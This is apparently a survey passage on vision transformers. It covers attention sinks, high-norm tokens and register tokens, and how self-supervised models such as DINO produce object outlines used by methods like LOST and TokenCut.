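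The first row separates the two kinds of sink directly, because the network depends on the value of a broadcast sink but not on that of a do-nothing sink. More surprisingly, the third row shows that a broadcast sink in these models mostly sends out the same vector whatever the image, unlike the broadcast sink in the artificial task. It is closer to the constant bias of Sun and colleagues than to a channel for information about the image.

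### Gating and a separate global pathway

If heads use sinks only because softmax leaves them no other way to do nothing, then an off switch should remove the sinks. Gating provides one by multiplying a token's attention output, entry by entry, by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the token itself:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{o}}_i = \sigma(W_g\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{b}_g)\odot\mathbf{o}_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For broadcasting, Fesser and colleagues added a global pathway alongside attention. It computes a weighted average of all tokens, $\mathbf{g}=\sum_j\pi_j W_V\mathbf{x}_j$, and adds $\gamma_i W_O\mathbf{g}$ to each token $i$, where the weights $\pi_j$ sum to 1 and $\gamma_i$ lies between 0 and 1. No token can attend to the average because it is not part of the sequence.

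On the artificial broadcast task, the pathway alone changed little, and one token still received 91% of the attention in the second layer. When the researchers also penalised the share of the attention update common to all tokens, this figure fell to 6%, with almost the same error (0.144 against 0.140).

They also trained four ViT-L models for 50 epochs on ImageNet with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. The last two columns of the table show the number of sinks per image across 23 layers with 16 heads each. A token counts as a sink if at least 90% of tokens give it half their attention or more.

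| Version | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | VOC 2012 overlap | Do-nothing sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.2% | 21.2% | 60.1% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gating | 61.0% | 21.6% | 59.5% | 0.00 | 3.80 |
| Pathway and penalty | 54.9% | 18.1% | 52.7% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gating, pathway and penalty | 60.6% | 21.7% | 61.0% | 0.03 | 0.53 |

Gating removed the do-nothing sinks, but the standard model had few of them. If a sink counts only when every token gives it at least half its attention, the standard model has only 0.02 do-nothing sinks per image, so the drop almost disappears. The rise in broadcast sinks is clearer and holds under this stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. Gating gives heads an off switch, yet the total number of sinks rose, which would be odd if sinks existed only to let heads do nothing. Fesser and colleagues conclude that gating shifts shared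 computation into broadcast sinks, and the pathway then takes over much of it.

The number of sinks is a poor guide to quality, since the version with the fewest broadcast sinks did worst on all three tests. However, each version was trained only once, and the two with the pathway also started with a different scaling of their layers' outputs, so the smaller differences in accuracy could have other causes. A separate series with three runs per version gives better evidence that gating helps dense tasks. In that series, gating raised overlap on ADE20K from 16.6% to 18.6% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged.

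### Image-specific contents and a constant effect

These interventions seem to contradict the probe results. Probes predict an image's class far more accurately from a high-norm token than from an ordinary one, as Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed for DINOv2-giant. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the test-time register starts as a vector of zeros, but a linear probe on its final state reaches 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as on the model's original high-norm tokens. However, swapping a broadcast sink's value between images changes little, and a constant key and value fully restore CLIP's accuracy.

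The two results are compatible because they concern different vectors. A probe reads the token's residual stream and can learn large weights for the stream's small entries. Other tokens receive only the sink's value vector, which the head computes after layer normalisation. In the example above, normalisation leaves the ordinary entries at about 0.06 beside a massive activation of about 28, so they have little effect on the value vector. A high-norm token can thus contain a good summary of the image that few heads pass on. It may contain this summary because it attends to the other tokens in every layer, as all tokens do, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

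High-norm tokens can therefore fairly be said to store information, but the interventions give little evidence that the network retrieves it, though they don't rule it out. Fesser and colleagues edited heads in which a sink dominates and measured the effect on patch tokens, so heads that attend to the sink more weakly, or the class token, could still use image-specific information. Jiang and colleagues replaced the high-norm tokens with a constant key and value in every head, but they measured only accuracy, which would not fall if other tokens supplied the same information. Their test also used CLIP, while the highest probe scores come from DINOv2.

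In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms in layer 8 of DINOv2-Small, and on the register tokens of the version that has them. Removing the five most active features lowered the cosine similarity to the original representations by 0.31% for the patches and 48.17% for the registers. They conclude that high-norm patches mainly carry texture and background. But DINOv2-Small has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so the patches they studied may be ordinary ones.

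The register result is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active features did almost as much damage (47.05%). Varma and colleagues found that replacing one register with its average changed almost nothing, while replacing a second abruptly lowered the similarity by about 0.5. But when Sun and colleagues fixed all four registers of a DINOv2 model of the same size at their averages, ImageNet accuracy barely fell. The results may differ partly because one concerns patch representations and the other classification accuracy.

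## Register tokens and other remedies

Darcet and colleagues proposed that models turn background patches into high-norm tokens because they need spare room for computation. If so, a model with spare tokens should leave its patches alone. They therefore added a few learned vectors, the register tokens, to the sequence after the patch embedding. With four registers, and leaving out the position embeddings, the input becomes

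$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{r}_1;\ \mathbf{r}_2;\ \mathbf{r}_3;\ \mathbf{r}_4;\ \mathbf{x}^1\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}^N\mathbf{E}]$$

Registers start out the same for every image and pass through every block like the other tokens. The network discards their outputs during both training and use. No loss applies to them directly, so training shapes them only through their effect on other tokens. Four registers increase the computation per image by less than 2%, and 16 by up to 6%.

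### Trials with three training methods

Darcet and colleagues trained a DeiT-III ViT-B, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-L, each with and without four registers. The registers removed the high-norm patch tokens in all three models. The table gives results from linear probes and, in the last two columns, the share of images in which LOST located an object correctly.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | NYU depth error | LOST, VOC 2007 | LOST, COCO |
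|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% | 38.9% | 0.511 | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7% | 39.1% | 0.512 | 27.1% | 25.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% | 26.6% | 0.702 | 38.8% | 31.0% |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1% | 26.7% | 0.661 | 37.1% | 27.9% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 46.6% | 0.378 | 35.3% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8% | 47.9% | 0.366 | 55.4% | 42.0% |

Adding registers barely changes most of the probe results. It greatly improves object discovery for DINOv2 and DeiT-III, though DINOv2 still falls short of the 61.9% that LOST reaches with the original DINO. OpenCLIP's object discovery score falls slightly. LOST runs on OpenCLIP's value vectors, which already filter out the artifacts, so registers had little to improve, but this doesn't explain why the score fell. Value vectors don't filter out artifacts in every model, since LOST also used them for DeiT-III,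 where registers more than doubled the score.

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 ViT-L/14 with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers to find out how many a model needs. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts and brought most of the benefit on dense tasks, where performance peaked at an intermediate number. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers, so the extra ones must do something besides absorbing artifacts.

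Registers take over both the high norms and the contents of the tokens they replace. In a model without registers, a linear classifier identified aircraft models with 73.3% accuracy from a high-norm token and 15.5% from an ordinary patch token. In a model with one register, it reached 71.1% from the register and 14.5% from a patch token. Ordinary patch tokens also kept nearly the same local information. A probe identified their position 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with four. The gains on dense tasks therefore probably come from the few patches that would otherwise have become high-norm tokens, not from better tokens everywhere.

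### Gains without high-norm tokens

Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the public DINOv2 models with and without registers. They confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the giant model and found small gains in ImageNet accuracy at every model size.

| DINOv2 model | Without registers | Gain in points | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15% | 0.50 | 81.65% |
| Base | 84.33% | 0.38 | 84.71% |
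| Large | 86.12% | 0.68 | 86.80% |
| Giant | 86.90% | 0.39 | 87.29% |

The Small and Base models gain about as much as the giant one even though they have no separate group of high-norm tokens, so removing such tokens can't explain their gains. There is only one pair of models per size, so differences of half a point could partly reflect variation between training runs, although all four differences are in the same direction. Bach and colleagues also found only modest gains in a small DeiT-III.

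Registers are now routine in new designs. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated ViT, uses four registers at every model size and gives them rotary embeddings with their own frequencies. Unrotated registers match patches differently depending on where the patches are, which *ViT-5* treats as an unwanted bias. But Mannes and colleagues found that DINOv3's unrotated tokens help preserve spatial structure, so this dependence on position can be useful. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses registers to exchange information between several images of a scene and keeps them for later tasks.

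### What registers contain

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on all the tokens of a DINOv2 ViT-B with four registers. Hundreds of features were active only on registers, while just one was active only on the class token, and it was active for every image. The register features responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and lens distortion. These descriptions come from looking at example images, and the feature counts depend partly on how the autoencoder divides its dictionary.

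Probes support part of this description. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, predicted an image's average colour from DINOv2's average patch token with an $R^2$ of 0.735, which rose to 0.820 when they added the four registers. When the probe received every patch token separately, the registers still raised $R^2$, from 0.573 to 0.663, while registers from other images gave no gain on average. Both scores were lower than with the average patch token, even though the full set of patches contains all the information in its average, so the probe evidently couldn't use everything it was given. The registers make colour easier to read, but the patches may also contain it.

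Drexlin and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct images from DINOv2's final tokens. A network given only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most objects and their arrangement. Adding the registers to all the patches reduced the pixel error by 3.3%. When they kept an image's patches but took the registers from a version with altered colours, the average colour of the output moved towards that of the altered version. Registers therefore hold image-specific information that a network can be trained to use, but these tests don't show whether DINOv2 itself uses it.

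For classification, the information in the registers seems mostly redundant. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the class token together with the average patch token. Adding all four registers to this input changed accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in the Small model, from 85.07% to 84.92% in Base, and from 86.62% to 86.74% in Large.

Registers in the same model can hold very different amounts of information about the image, and one that attracts a lot of attention can apparently contain little that identifies it. In *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, Parodi and Segado (2026) probed each register of the small DINOv2 and DINOv3 models for the image's class. Three of DINOv2's registers reached 61 to 64% accuracy. In DINOv3, one reached 50.1%, while the register that drew the most attention from the class token (21.1%) reached only 3.0%.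 *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in image generators, where the registers with the highest norms gave the lowest probe accuracy and those with moderate norms held varied information about the image.

### Deleting registers and averaging them

Varma and colleagues conclude, mainly from the ablation described earlier, that registers hold high-level concepts and matter far more to the model than high-norm patches do. But removing the five least active autoencoder features from the registers did almost as much damage as removing the five most active ones, so the damage can't depend much on the choice of features.

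Two aspects of the experimental design could explain this. The autoencoder keeps only six features active per token, so if Varma and colleagues ranked the active features token by token, the two sets of five share at least four features. The reconstructed registers also have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals, so inserting them could disturb the network even with no features removed. A run without any removal would measure that disturbance.

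The comparison with high-norm patches has a more basic problem because, as noted earlier, those patches were probably ordinary. Altering a few ordinary patches does little harm. Parodi and Segado found that zeroing four random patches had a negligible effect. The semantic labels are also uncertain, because a vision-language model wrote them from the image patches that activated each feature most, and registers do not correspond to any patch.

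Varma and colleagues suggest that the registers mainly stabilise the network. When they disturbed more than one register, the same few autoencoder features dominated regardless of the image. Parodi and Segado offer better evidence for such a role. Zeroing all four registers in the final layer of the small DINOv3 lowered classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4% and segmentation overlap from 78.5% to 47.6%. Replacing them with their averages over 5,000 images changed classification accuracy by only 0.1 points (0.3 in DINOv2). Classification therefore depends on the registers being present but hardly on their image-specific contents, which agrees with the finding that constant keys and values restored OpenCLIP's accuracy. The same may not hold for segmentation, because Varma and colleagues found that averaging two registers sharply changes the patch representations.

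Zeroing the class token in DINOv2 without registers reduced the accuracy of matching patches between images from 72.0% to 56.1%. With registers, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%. Parodi and Segado infer that registers have taken over the class token's role in supporting the patches. The class token may simply have served as an attention sink, since it receives 20 to 36% of the patches' attention in the version without registers.

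### Clean maps that mislead

Registers make attention maps look more plausible, but in large models the maps may be of little use for explaining the output. Lappe and Giese measured how the class token divides its attention in the last layer of DINOv2. In the Small and Base versions, most of it goes to patches. The Large and giant versions put more on registers, and for some images the giant model puts almost none on patches.

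An output computed from the patches alone closely matches the full output in the smaller models but not in the larger ones. For one image processed by the giant model, the attention map was clean and accurately showed where the patches' part of the output came from. However, that part had a cosine similarity of $-0.0092$ to the attention layer's total output, so it did not resemble the total. Lappe and Giese note that not every image shows a mismatch this large.

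They also tested whether the patch part contains class information. They trained a classifier on full outputs, using one image per class, then tested it on outputs computed from patches alone. It did poorly for the two larger models. This test exaggerates the problem if registers contribute a large constant, because removing it shifts every output away from what the classifier learned. CKA subtracts the averages first, so a constant shift can't explain the mismatch it shows. In the giant model, outputs from registers alone matched the full output better than outputs from patches alone did.

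For this to happen, registers must carry information that varies between images. The giant model's highest-norm register looks almost constant across images (average cosine similarity 0.9989), but Lappe and Giese found that layer normalisation scales down the few extreme dimensions responsible for this similarity before the attention step. Image-specific values in the other dimensions can therefore still have an effect.

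Sun and colleagues found that fixing DINOv2's registers at their averages barely changes accuracy, which seems to contradict this. But they fixed the registers in every layer, so the class token could have collected the same information from patches earlier in the network. They also measured only accuracy, and the class can still be predicted from the output even if the output arranges images differently.

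Lappe and Giese suspect that very large models finish most of the image-level task before the last layer and then keep the result in a few tokens. They recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers, and preventing high-norm patches by training neighbouring patches to have similar tokens. This would force the last layer to build its summary from patches. The attention map still wouldn't be a reliable guide to pixels, because patch tokens exchange information before the last layer. Registers are also not the only cause of the mismatch, since the giant model without them shows it too.

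### Lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm tokens are a late symptom of a broader problem. They measure the similarity of each final patch token $\mathbf{z}_p$ to the class token, which they call the Patch Score:

$$s_p = \frac{\mathbf{z}_p\cdot\mathbf{z}_{\text{cls}}}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_p\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{z}_{\text{cls}}\rVert}$$

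Their second measure, Point-in-Box, is the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's bounding box. They compute it on ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object. For convolutional networks, they use the average of the final features in place of the class token.

On Point-in-Box, a supervised ViT scored only 42.7%, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. Adding registers removed the ViT's high-norm tokens, but its score was still only 41.5%. In OpenCLIP, the score fell from 39.8% to 37.6% with registers. DINO has no high-norm tokens, yet it scored about 45%, compared with 71.1% for a ResNet trained with the same method. High norms and class-like background tokens are therefore separate phenomena, and registers remove only the high norms.

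Shi and colleagues call their explanation lazy aggregation. Labels and captions apply to the whole image, so they don't indicate which patches show the object. Attention can spread information about the object to any patch, and most patches are background. They argue that the easiest way to reduce the loss is therefore to let background tokens represent the image's class. Point-in-Box was low at the start of training and rose only from about 0.42 to 0.44 as accuracy improved.

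They tested the two proposed causes separately. Enlarging a ViT-Base's patches from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the share of background tokens by about 10% and raised Point-in-Box from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. They present this as a test of coarse supervision, although they changed only the patches, not the labels. Restricting attention is a more direct test of the other cause. The table shows the effect of replacing global attention in a ViT-Small with attention inside small windows.

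| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

Versions with less global attention have fewer class-like background tokens. But the last version is also much less accurate, so part of the drop could be because it has less class information to spread.

When Shi and colleagues hid more than half of a ViT-B/16's input patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, accuracy held steady or rose by up to 1.2 points. Hiding the lowest-scoring patches reduced it sharply. The first result shows that the classifier doesn't need the background's pixels, although Shi and colleagues take it as support for the model's reliance on background. The high-scoring tokens must have received their class information from the object. Because the experiment alters the input image and not the tokens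 inside the network, it doesn't test whether the model needs those tokens for its internal computation.

Fel and colleagues describe a similar pattern but don't call it a shortcut. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features for a linear classifier was active across the background but not on the object. This activation disappeared when they masked the object. They call these features "Elsewhere" features because they seem to indicate that the object is present, but in another patch. A background token with such a feature contains class information but can still be distinguished from the object's tokens, so class information in background tokens does not necessarily mean that the model has failed to locate the object. The evidence consists of examples from one DINOv2 model, which had registers.

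### Building the summary from selected patches

Shi and colleagues' remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms its summary of the image. For each final patch token, it smooths the list of $D$ numbers with a Fourier filter that removes rapid changes from one number to the next. If $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ the smoothed version, the stability score is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{|\hat{x}_{ij}-x_{ij}|+\varepsilon}$$

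A value scores about 19 if smoothing changes it from 2.0 to 1.9, and about 1 if smoothing changes it from 2.0 to 1.0. For each dimension $j$, the network averages $x_{ij}$ over the $K$ highest-scoring patches, which can differ between dimensions. The $D$ averages together replace the class token.

The remedy lowered the high norms and improved results on every test in the table. Zero-shot segmentation compares patch tokens with the text embeddings of class names. Detection uses a frozen CLIP to find objects from categories absent from the detector's training data.

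| Test | Model | Standard | LaSt-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-Box | Supervised ViT | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| Point-in-Box | DINO | 44.5% | 69.7% |
| Point-in-Box | CLIP | 39.8% | 50.1% |
| Zero-shot segmentation, VOC | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.0% | 75.0% |
| Zero-shot segmentation, VOC | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.1% | 72.4% |
| Zero-shot segmentation, ADE20K | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Detection of new categories, COCO | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 17.5% | 33.3% |
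| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | DINO ViT-S | 61.9% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the standard figure comes from LOST, while LaSt-ViT locates objects by thresholding the Patch Score, so both the network and the method differ between the two results.

Shi and colleagues justify the filter by suggesting that the numbers in an object patch's token vary less from one to the next. But the order of the numbers in a transformer's token is arbitrary. Reordering them, with matching changes to the weights, alters the stability scores but not what the network computes. The filter can become meaningful only if training with it arranges the numbers to suit it. A comparison of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 models suggests that the choice of filter matters less than the selection itself.

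| How the model forms its summary | ImageNet accuracy | VOC segmentation | COCO segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Largest value in each dimension | 53.1% | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=1$ | 53.5% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=98$ | 56.2% | 75.9% | 18.0% |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=196$ (plain average) | 55.3% | 13.5% | 4.8% |

Taking the largest value in each dimension achieves 94% of the gain on VOC but loses 2.7 points on ImageNet. Averaging all patches achieves almost none of that gain. The training signal can explain the difference. Averaging pushes every patch token equally towards the image's class, whatever the patch shows. Selecting patches for each dimension limits the push in that dimension to those patches, so the others can stay different.

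### Whether high-norm tokens do needed work

Darcet and colleagues think the work done in high-norm tokens is useful and only its location is harmful, whereas Shi and colleagues think the use of background tokens is a shortcut that better training avoids. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the first view for networks that have finished training, because silencing the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by almost 16 points unless another token took over the work. LaSt-ViT supports the second view for networks still in training. It lowers the high norms without adding registers and loses no accuracy when enough patches are selected, so a network can learn to do without a mechanism that it might otherwise come to depend on.

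The timing fits the claim that high norms are a late effect of lazy aggregation. Class-like background tokens appear from the start of training, while high-norm tokens appear in DINOv2 only after a third of it. But lazy aggregation could come first without causing high norms, and LaSt-ViT changes the training signal for every patch, so it could remove both for different reasons. The evidence for the storage account also comes mainly from large DINOv2 models, whereas Shi and colleagues' self-supervised results come from DINO, which has no high-norm tokens to remove. Training a large DINOv2 with selective pooling and no registers would test whether such a model needs them.

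## Object outlines that appear without segmentation labels

Caron and colleagues found that in the last block of the original DINO, the class token's attention map often follows the outline of the main object, even though training uses no object masks. They also found that different heads attend to different objects or parts, including small ones such as a flag and partly hidden ones such as bushes.

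### Comparing attention maps with true masks

To measure this, Caron and colleagues turned attention maps into masks. They kept the patches with the largest weights until these held 60% of the class token's attention to the patches. They then compared the result with hand-drawn masks for the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012. If $M$ is the attention mask and $G$ the true one, the overlap is

$$J(M,G) = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}$$

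The table gives the average overlap, using the best head of each network.

| Training | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.9% | 44.7% |
| Labels | 27.3% | 23.7% |
| None (random weights) | 22.0% | 21.8% |

The score for random weights is about what a mask unrelated to the image would get. If the object covers 25% of an image and the mask a random 60%, they share 15% of the image and together cover 70%, an overlap of 21%. Random weights are a lenient baseline, though, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and a fixed blob in the middle would probably do better. The comparison with the supervised network is more informative, since it has the same architecture and learned from the same images. (An appendix to the paper gives the same ViT-S/16 scores for masks that keep 80% of the attention, so one of the two percentages is presumably a mistake.)

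This test measures only where the class token attends. Caron and colleagues tested the patch tokens on DAVIS 2017, a set of videos with object masks. The method starts from the true mask of the first frame and labels the patches of each new frame by matching them to the most similar patches in preceding frames, with no further training. The score averages region overlap and contour accuracy. DINO's ViT-S/8 scored 69.9%, compared with 66.0% for the supervised ViT-S/8 and 81.8% for a network trained on labelled videos.

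The supervised network is only 4 points behind DINO on the DAVIS video benchmark, compared with 21 in the attention test. Its patch tokens evidently distinguish objects much better than its attention map suggests. Patch size affected the DAVIS score more than labels did. DINO's ViT-S/16 scored 61.8%, 8 points less than its ViT-S/8.

### How DINO's training could produce outlines

DINO's loss contains no term for single patches, so the outlines must be a by-product of matching whole crops. From each training image, DINO takes two large crops, which typically cover more than half of it, and several small ones, which cover less. It also changes their colours and blurs them at random. The student receives all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. Each network turns its class token into a list of 65,536 scores, $g_s$ for the student and $g_t$ for the teacher, and a softmax converts these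 into probabilities:

$$P_t(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x)-\mathbf{c}}{\tau_t}\right), \qquad P_s(x') = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x')}{\tau_s}\right)$$

The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every other crop of the same image:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{large}}\ \sum_{x'\neq x} P_t(x)\cdot\log P_s(x')$$

With two large and six small crops, the loss compares 14 pairs, and in 12 of them the student's input is a small crop. If that crop shows only a dog's ear, the student may have to predict what the teacher computes from a crop showing most of the dog.

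This loss would be small if both networks gave the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. Centring and sharpening prevent it. Centring subtracts $\mathbf{c}$, a running average of the teacher's outputs, so that no single entry can dominate for all images. Centring alone would push the output towards equal probabilities for all entries. Sharpening counteracts that by giving the teacher a lower temperature than the student ($\tau_t$ between 0.04 and 0.07, $\tau_s = 0.1$). If two scores differ by 0.1, their probabilities differ by a factor of 2.7 at a temperature of 0.1 and by a factor of 12 at 0.04.

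Outlines might appear because crops of one photograph often share the main object but contain different pieces of background. A class token that draws mainly on object patches will then give more consistent outputs across crops, which lowers the loss.

Caron and colleagues measured the overlap for several other ways of training a ViT-S/16, and the results support only part of this account.

| Training method | Main difference from DINO | Overlap |
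|---|---|---|
| DINO | – | 45.9% |
| DINO, large crops only | No small crops | 45.1% |
| MoCo-v2 | Contrastive loss | 46.3% |
| BYOL | Squared-error loss and an extra prediction network | 47.8% |
| SwAV | No slowly updated teacher, and another method of preventing collapse | 46.8% |

Removing the small crops lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 72.5% but hardly changed the outlines. The outlines therefore don't depend on predicting the whole from a small part, although two large crops can still differ in their background. The slow teacher isn't essential either. DINO collapses without it, but SwAV has no such teacher and its attention follows objects just as well. DINO also collapses without centring or sharpening, so it needs both to train, but this doesn't show that they contribute to the outlines. All five methods match different views of the same image.

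### From patch similarity to a box

An attention map is a blurred picture of where objects are, and turning it into a usable box works only moderately well. Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, got better boxes by leaving the class token out and comparing the patches with each other. Their method, LOST, takes the key vector $\mathbf{f}_p$ of every patch $p$ in the last attention layer, with all heads joined end to end. It links two patches if their keys have a non-negative dot product, and counts the links of each patch:

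$$a_{pq} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathbf{f}_p\cdot\mathbf{f}_q \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad d_p = \sum_q a_{pq}$$

The patch with the fewest links becomes the seed. This assumes that patches of an object resemble each other but not the background, and that the object is smaller than the background. In an ideal image with 100 object patches and 300 background patches, each object patch has 100 links and each background patch has 300, so the seed is an object patch.

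LOST then expands the seed. From the 100 patches with the fewest links, it keeps those linked to the seed and sums their keys. It adds every patch whose key has a non-negative dot product with this sum to the mask. Finally, it discards the parts of the mask not connected to the seed in the image and draws a box around the rest.

The usual score is the share of images in which the predicted box overlaps a true object box by more than 50%. On PASCAL VOC 2007 with DINO's ViT-S/16, a box drawn around the most attended patches of the class token's best head scored 45.8%, while LOST, which uses similarities between patches, scored 61.9%. Training an ordinary object detector on LOST's boxes raised the score to 65.7%.

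When an object fills most of the image, the seed can be in the background. Siméoni and colleagues suggest using the class token's attention to detect this. A later method, MaskDistill, takes its seeds directly from that attention, according to *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (2023).

TokenCut, introduced by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, uses the same keys but divides the whole graph at once instead of growing a region from one patch. The link $E_{ij}$ between two patches is 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise. TokenCut looks for the division into two groups $A$ and $B$ that minimises

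$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

where $C$ adds up the links between two sets and $V$ is the set of all patches. The denominators discourage cutting off a single patch. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so TokenCut lets each patch have a real number $y_i$ instead of a group label. The best $\mathbf{y}$ is then the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue of

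$$(D-E)\,\mathbf{y} = \lambda D\,\mathbf{y}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total links $d_i$ of each patch. TokenCut splits the patches at the average of $\mathbf{y}$ and takes the side with the largest absolute value as the object. The reason is that the solution satisfies $\sum_i d_i y_i = 0$. In the ideal image above, ignoring the tiny links between the groups, this gives $100\cdot100\,y_{\text{obj}} + 300\cdot300\,y_{\text{bg}} = 0$, so the object's values are nine times as large as the background's, with the opposite sign. TokenCut therefore also assumes that the object is the smaller group.

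TokenCut scored 68.8% on VOC 2007 with the same DINO network. It is also less sensitive to patch size than LOST, which fell to 55.5% with ViT-S/8 while TokenCut still reached 67.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute LOST's drop to its fixed limit of 100 patches, which can't cover an object when patches are small. A low score can therefore come from the method rather than the network's features.

TokenCut scored 66.2% with a ViT-S/16 trained by MoCo-v3, another self-supervised method, so good boxes don't depend on DINO's loss. The architecture does seem to matter, since LOST scored only 36.8% with a ResNet-50 trained by DINO, hardly more than the 33.5% it scored with a ResNet-50 trained on labels.

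### Whether self-supervision is the cause

Caron and colleagues found outlines in every self-supervised ViT they compared but not in the supervised one. However, they examined only the last layer. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 60% test on every layer of six ViT-B/16 models: DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, BEiT (which, like MAE, predicts hidden patches), CLIP and a supervised network. The test used images with masks from PartImageNet, and the researchers recorded the best head in each layer.

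In all six models, the overlap stopped rising between layers 3 and 6. MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT reached overlaps comparable with DINO's. The supervised network and CLIP did not overtake the other four, but came closer to them in the early and middle layers than in later ones. The overlap for both the supervised network and CLIP dropped clearly around the middle of the network.

The drop coincides with a change in attention in the later layers of these two models, where many heads concentrate on the same few scattered patches. The positions of these patches vary from image to image and have no apparent relation to the objects. These patterns resemble the peaks that Darcet and colleagues later traced to high-norm tokens. If a few background patches hold most of the attention, the mask consists mainly of them, whatever the other patches contain. The patterns were weaker in a CLIP model with 32-pixel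 patches, which also kept a much better overlap in its later layers, so caption training alone doesn't prevent outlines from appearing in later layers.

MAE and BEiT are also evidence against the idea that outlines come from matching views, because neither method compares two crops of an image. The quality of their maps varies, however, and attention does not follow objects well in BEiT's last layers, which have to predict the hidden patches.

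On DAVIS, supervised features again did better than supervised attention. When Walmer and colleagues chose the best layer of each model, the supervised network scored 59% (layer 8), CLIP 60% (layer 9), DINO 60% (layer 12) and MoCo-v3 61% (layer 11). MAE scored lowest of the six, at 54%. Comparing only the last layers would have made the supervised network seem worse at this task than it is.

Changing the architecture can produce late outlines even with labels. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, studied CRATE, a transformer whose layers come from a mathematical objective. Each layer first moves the tokens towards a small number of low-dimensional subspaces and then makes them sparse, so that most of their entries are zero. In the attention step, one matrix $U$ per head replaces the separate query, key and value matrices.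 The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(U^\top\mathbf{z}_i)\cdot(U^\top\mathbf{z}_j)$$

A token therefore attends to tokens that resemble it within the head's subspace. A sparse-coding step called ISTA replaces the MLP.

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary ViTs with labels, using the same data, number of steps and optimiser, and compared masks from their attention maps on PASCAL VOC 2012. The small CRATE with 8-pixel patches reached an overlap of 23.9%, compared with 14.1% for the supervised ViT-S/8 and 27.0% for DINO's. CRATE's lead over the supervised ViT was smaller in the larger Base versions, which scored 23.6% and 19.2%. Caron and colleagues report 44.7% for DINO's ViT-S/8 on the same dataset, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

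They also swapped each of the two components separately. The last column shows detection scores on COCO from MaskCut, which applies normalised cuts repeatedly to find several objects.

| Attention | Second step | Overlap, VOC 2012 | Detection score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared matrix | ISTA | 23.9% | 2.1 |
| Shared matrix | MLP | 22.0% | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | ISTA | 18.4% | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | MLP (a standard ViT) | 14.1% | 0.1 |

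Sharing the matrix accounts for most of the improvement in the attention maps. Part of that improvement may only reflect what the maps display, because with a shared matrix an attention map shows each patch's similarity to the class token. The detection score is less affected by this because it uses the patch representations, and it improves noticeably only when both components change. But all these detection scores are low. In a separate comparison, DINO's ViT-S/8 scored 5.0 and CRATE scored 2.9.

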